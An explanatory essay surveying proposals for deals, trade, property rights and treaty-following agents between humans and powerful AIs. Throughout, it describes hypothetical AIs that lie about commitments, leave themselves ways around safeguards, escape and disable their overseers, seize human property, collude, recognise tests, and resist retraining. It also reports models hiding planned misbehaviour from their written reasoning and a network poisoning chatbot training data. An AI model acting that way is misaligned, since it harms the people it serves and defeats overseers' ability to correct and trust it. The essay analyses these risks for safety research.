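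People often keep promises out of honour, even when they could get away with cheating. The supplement attributes this to a shortcut in evolution. Natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced an instinctive dislike of cheating instead. AI training probably won't find the same shortcut. A capable AI could keep its promises only when that was useful.

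Human honour also tends to fail when one side becomes much stronger. European colonists, for example, broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist them. Developers might train an AI on examples of kept promises, but the supplement predicts that a superintelligence would satisfy the resulting preference in some strange way that doesn't help people. Nobody can test this prediction yet. Language models learn from human writing, so they might acquire something closer to human honour than the supplement predicts. The supplement acknowledges that weaker AIs may keep deals for this reason, but predicts that they will stop doing so as they become superintelligent.

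An AI without honour might still have practical reasons to make a deal. Suppose a reckless developer is two months away from building a rival superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Humanity and the first AI would both gain from an agreement, and the AI might be able to bind itself to it. But people couldn't tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

The supplement compares people deciding whether to trust an AI's commitment to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer needs to be at least 80% sure the car works, and the salesman's assurances don't help. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its network, but people would have to trust the tools. It could also help design safeguards, but an AI clever enough to do that could leave itself a way around them.

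Desperation makes the problem worse. If people would release the AI no matter what they found, it has no reason to change its goals. Someone facing near-certain death might still accept a 5% chance that the AI will keep its word, but accepting doesn't raise that chance.

The AI that makes the promise also differs from the superintelligence that would have to keep it. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. One reply is that an agent that values keeping promises has reason to preserve that value in its successors, as it would any other goal. But a young AI might not know how to do so, and might be wrong about what it will want later. People would therefore have to predict the goals of a mind that doesn't exist yet. The difficulty of doing this is the part of the argument with the most evidence, since current tools often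 miss a goal that a model already has.

Two superintelligences could avoid these problems by reading each other's minds, much as two FairBots do, or by building a joint successor. If people could read a young AI's mind, and would really refuse to release it if it was going to cheat, the AI would have a reason to be honest with them too. The supplement adds that people should keep their own promises to AIs, unlike the users who offered ChatGPT $2,000 for a better answer without meaning to pay.

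### Could trade keep the peace?

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a basis for peace that doesn't require honour. Salib, a law professor, explained it to Filan in the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. If the AI's goals differ from the owner's, the owner will want to retrain it or switch it off, and will have the legal right to do so. The AI therefore has reason to escape and to disable people before they can stop it, while people who expect this have reason to act first. Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

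Salib and Goldstein would give sufficiently capable AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Salib accepts that a contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no judge would be left to enforce it. He relies instead on ordinary trades, such as people selling an AI computing time in return for a cure for one kind of cancer. If either side broke such a contract, a court could still order it to do what it had promised.

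Each deal would be small, but the two sides could trade every day, and a war would end all future trade. In Salib's model, the trade eventually becomes worth more than victory. When Filan asked whether reputation could support this trade without legal rights, Salib thought it could support some, but said larger deals are difficult because an AI's owner can now legally take everything in the AI's account.

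The basic model excludes AIs that have nothing to fear from people. Such an AI would prefer an easy victory to peace, so attacking would not leave both sides worse off. Salib suggests that it might still choose not to attack if trade with people were valuable enough.

Trade with people would have to be very valuable to keep an AI from attacking, because the winner of a war keeps what it seizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gets 4 units a year from trading with people and could get 10 a year from the land, power stations and chips that they use. It would lose 50 units in a war. Winning would add 6 a year, which is worth 60 in total at a yearly discount factor of 0.9 but only 30 at 0.8. The AI would therefore attack only if it were patient enough, whereas in most repeated games patience makes peace easier to maintain.

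### When a powerful AI would hold back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about patience because he assumes that an AI needs what people produce. His AI wants to make paperclips, doesn't care about human welfare, and needs zinc that belongs to people, which it can buy or steal. He first assumes that people can punish theft, then gradually weakens their position.

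| People's position | What the AI does | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing costs them less than putting up with the theft |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival AI | Takes only some of the zinc | The AI is patient enough |
| They can't punish it or leave | Taxes them | The AI is patient enough |
| They face an AI with only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance for zinc they haven't yet produced | The AI is patient enough |

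The second and third cases depend on the same condition. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *T* what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share, and *s* what it gets in each later period if it has already taken everything. The AI does at least as well by taking a moderate share when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 10 and *T* is 6, while *s* is only 2 because people who have lost everything leave or stop working. The AI then holds back if its discount factor is at least one half. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software can have backups and doesn't die of old age.

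He adapts the last case from a model of bandits in precolonial Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay first and wait for delivery. Suppose zinc is worth 4 to it on delivery, while ignoring people and doing something else is worth 3 now. It will pay in advance if one unit of value at delivery is worth at least 0.75 to it today.

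Thompson concludes that an AI would steal without restraint only if people can't punish it, they can't leave, and it is impatient. This offers only modest safety, since he accepts that a patient AI might enslave people. He argues that it would keep them healthy and educated so that they produce more.

If people can no longer punish a breach, whether the AI keeps an agreement depends on whether it needs their work. Thompson argues that even an AI that is better than people at everything would leave them some tasks, because its own time would be more valuable elsewhere. But people also use land and energy. If the AI could produce more zinc by giving these to its own machines, taking everything would increase its later income instead of reducing it. In the formula, *s* would be greater than *T*, and no discount factor below 1 would satisfy the condition, so the AI would take everything however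 patient it was. With *s* at 7, for example, 3δ would have to be at least 4.

Moving to a rival AI helps people only while the AIs compete. Thompson notes that if they collude, people face a monopolist again. AIs that could make binding commitments to each other would find collusion much easier, since they could agree how much to take and punish any AI that offered people better terms. Refusing to produce is also harder than in Thompson's model, which treats humanity as a single party. An AI could threaten people one at a time until they went back to work.

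He also briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people only as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. But if the AI wanted what they offered and nobody could punish it, it could take the payment and carry on.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs might respect human property even if they have no use for human work. He made the case to Filan in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages, make contracts and own the same kinds of property as people. Humans could then live on income from land and shares.

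Assadi's example is Alaska, where the total value of all property is about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He argues that they don't do this largely because everyone would then worry about being next and have less reason to work or invest. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

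Filan objected that AIs could draw a line between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi replied that newer models will make today's useful AIs obsolete too, so today's AIs would not want to establish a rule that the useless lose everything. The most advanced AIs might not fear becoming obsolete, but they might employ weaker ones that do. If the weaker AIs did 40% of the work, they could respond to an attack on human property by striking or demanding higher wages. Filan suggested that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first.

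His argument becomes stronger as AIs grow richer. Suppose a weaker AI owns 40 units and would receive 5 more if the AIs divided up human property. It should object if the precedent creates more than a one-in-nine chance that it will later lose everything. If human property is so small by comparison that the AI's share would be only 0.1 units, it should object if that chance is more than about a quarter of 1%.

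But the argument weakens as AIs get better at making commitments. If they could all bind themselves to take human property and never each other's, the weaker AIs would have nothing to fear, and even a gain of 0.1 would be worth having. Assadi doubts that property rights limited to AIs, or to those best at coordinating, would be viable. People would be relying on him to be right, because the methods that could prevent wars between AIs might also let them make such an agreement.

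It is also unclear who would build AIs that could demand wages, since a company has little reason to pay for training a system that can then leave. Assadi suggested that the company could keep a share of the AI's earnings, or train it to hand over its wages voluntarily. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could presumably train it to do whatever else the company wanted, which would make property rights much less important for safety. Assadi agreed that his proposal would matter much less if such training were certain to work forever. But he expects the first AIs to be easy to align and their successors' values to drift, and people would then need another form of protection.

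### Laws that AIs might not need

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson makes an earlier case for relying on shared institutions. He compares people in an age of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. Sharing the same law matters because robots could not then easily remove people's protection without weakening their own.

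Dai quotes this passage in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* and draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks trying to preserve human laws for AIs to use would probably be futile, because AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He adds that even if many people survived in retirement, humanity would most likely still lose an astronomical amount of potential value.

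Dai's argument is most convincing if all the powerful AIs merge. If several groups remained, they would still need rules for dealing with each other, but those rules wouldn't have to cover people. Hanson's hope seems more realistic if AIs first spend decades using the same courts, contracts and land titles as people, because separating human property from the rest would then be more disruptive. A rapid transition would leave little time for AIs and people to become tied together in this way.

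Dai's second implication concerns human control. Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. Suppose A is corrigible and B isn't. If A's overseers keep their power over the joint successor, they gain control of B's resources as well, so B will refuse to merge. If they lose that power, A is no longer corrigible. An AI under human control may therefore be unable to merge with one that isn't, or with one that answers to different people.

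If merging brings a large advantage, corrigible AIs will fall behind, and developers will be under pressure to give up control. Dai concludes that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. He sees this as a reason to be pessimistic about some methods.

Smaller commitments have the same problem, since B can't rely on A's promise if A's developer might retrain A the next day. A's overseers could join the agreement and promise not to change A's commitments without B's consent, while keeping the power to correct A in other ways. B would then have to trust the overseers as well as A, and for the most powerful AIs the overseers might be governments.

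### Can states bind the AI agents that act for them?

Existing agreements between states offer little to build on. As of late 2026, some are declarations without legal force, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds states that ratify it, but it has no court or penalties of its own and doesn't cover national defence.

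Even a much stronger agreement might fail if the parties' AI agents were willing to break the law. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, argued this before today's agents existed. He imagines two companies, X and Y, that agree to take safety measures and share the profits from AGI equally. An AI that wants to enrich Y's shareholders could create a hidden agent that earns money and mails cheques directly to them. If the AI earned 100 units and sent 80 this way, X would receive 10 units instead of 50. The AI might also corrupt the court that heard X's complaint. Because X can foresee this, it has little reason to accept Y's promise.

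As a remedy, O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only "law-following" AI agents. A neutral inspector would check the agents without disclosing any secrets. In any dispute, each company could use only AI that was equally available to the other, so neither could win merely by having a better AI lawyer.

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order required it to breach a particular treaty. The officials who carry out treaties today sometimes refuse illegal orders, leak them to the press or fear prosecution. A loyal AI agent without legal limits might do none of these things. It might even break a treaty without an order if it calculated that its state would benefit. Other states couldn't tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

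The article describes how such an agent could reason before it accepts a goal or takes an action:

1. It looks for possible conflicts between the treaty and its goal or plan.
2. It finds the relevant clauses and works out what they could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach.
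5. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, it refuses, and it may suggest another way to reach the goal.

Suppose a treaty bans attacks on power grids but not spying, and sets the acceptable risk of a breach at 5%. A government orders its agent to map a rival's grid and plant software that could shut it down. The agent might put the risk at 3% for the mapping and 90% for the software, so it would map the grid but refuse to plant the software. Reasoning at length about every action would take a lot of computation, but agents could use simple rules in routine cases and reuse earlier analyses.

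The agent refuses to break the treaty because its designers built it to refuse, not because it expects a violation to harm its state. An agent that only weighed consequences would break the treaty whenever the expected benefit was large enough.

### How the other side could check

A rival state would want evidence that the agent really follows the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* cites several grounds for doubting that the agent's written reasoning is reliable evidence. Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, which interpreters should establish from what states do and accept as law. The models described this method correctly, but further questioning showed that they had run a general search that included unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. When other researchers penalized models for openly planning to misbehave, the models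 learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning.

The parties could instead test the agents until they were satisfied with the agents' decisions, without knowing how the agents reached them. If an agent passed 1,000 independent tests, the parties could be 95% confident that it would breach the treaty in no more than about 0.3% of similar cases. At that rate, an agent that made 100,000 decisions a year could commit 300 breaches. The estimate also assumes that the agent can't recognize a test. A highly capable agent might also justify a breach so cleverly that human lawyers wouldn't notice the flaw.

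The parties would also have to know that the agents they tested were the ones in use, and that no government had given the forbidden task to another department whose agents weren't covered. A missed payment to another state would be easy to notice, but secret use of AI to automate AI research might stay hidden for a long time. The article accepts that present agents are too unreliable for such a system and presents it as a plan for more capable ones.

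### Who decides what the treaty means?

Each agent would have to interpret the treaty before it acted. The usual rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter reads the terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers the parties' later agreements and conduct, and may consult the negotiating records if the meaning is still unclear.

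AI systems have some of the skills this requires. In a 2025 international law competition for students, judges gave AI-written submissions average to superior scores without knowing that an AI had written them, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the writing. But skill doesn't make an interpreter impartial. When a clause has two defensible readings, a judge would choose the better one, while a government lawyer would choose the one that helped the government. States will probably want their agents to act more like the lawyer, so two agents could follow the same text and behave differently. A rule in O'Keefe's proposal for companies would help by requiring any unclear term to be read in the way that restricts the agents more.

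Someone could also tamper with the evidence agents use. A pro-Russian network of websites has published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence language models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. A state could similarly flood the internet with false accounts of how the parties had applied a treaty. The parties could prevent this by limiting their agents to an authenticated set of records. They could also write their own rules of interpretation and appoint an arbitral body whose rulings the agents must follow. The body's members would hold a great deal of power, and each state would want to influence who was appointed.

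A clever agent might conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it, because it is neither a party to the treaty nor legally an agent of the state. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends closing this loophole by stating in the treaty that each government is responsible for what its agents do. It advises against making the agents legal persons under international law, since this could let governments avoid blame.

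### Promises that outlast a change in power

Treaty-following agents might be most useful when one state is about to become much stronger than another. A state that leads in AI could promise to share the benefits with those that fall behind, but the weaker states would have little reason to believe this promise, as with Fearon's rising powers. If the leading state's agents made the payments and refused any order to stop, the promise might hold after the change in power.

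But if the government can retrain its agents, the promise lasts only as long as the government wants it to. Agents that resisted retraining would make the promise more secure, but like Consensus-1, they would also make mistakes in the treaty harder to correct.
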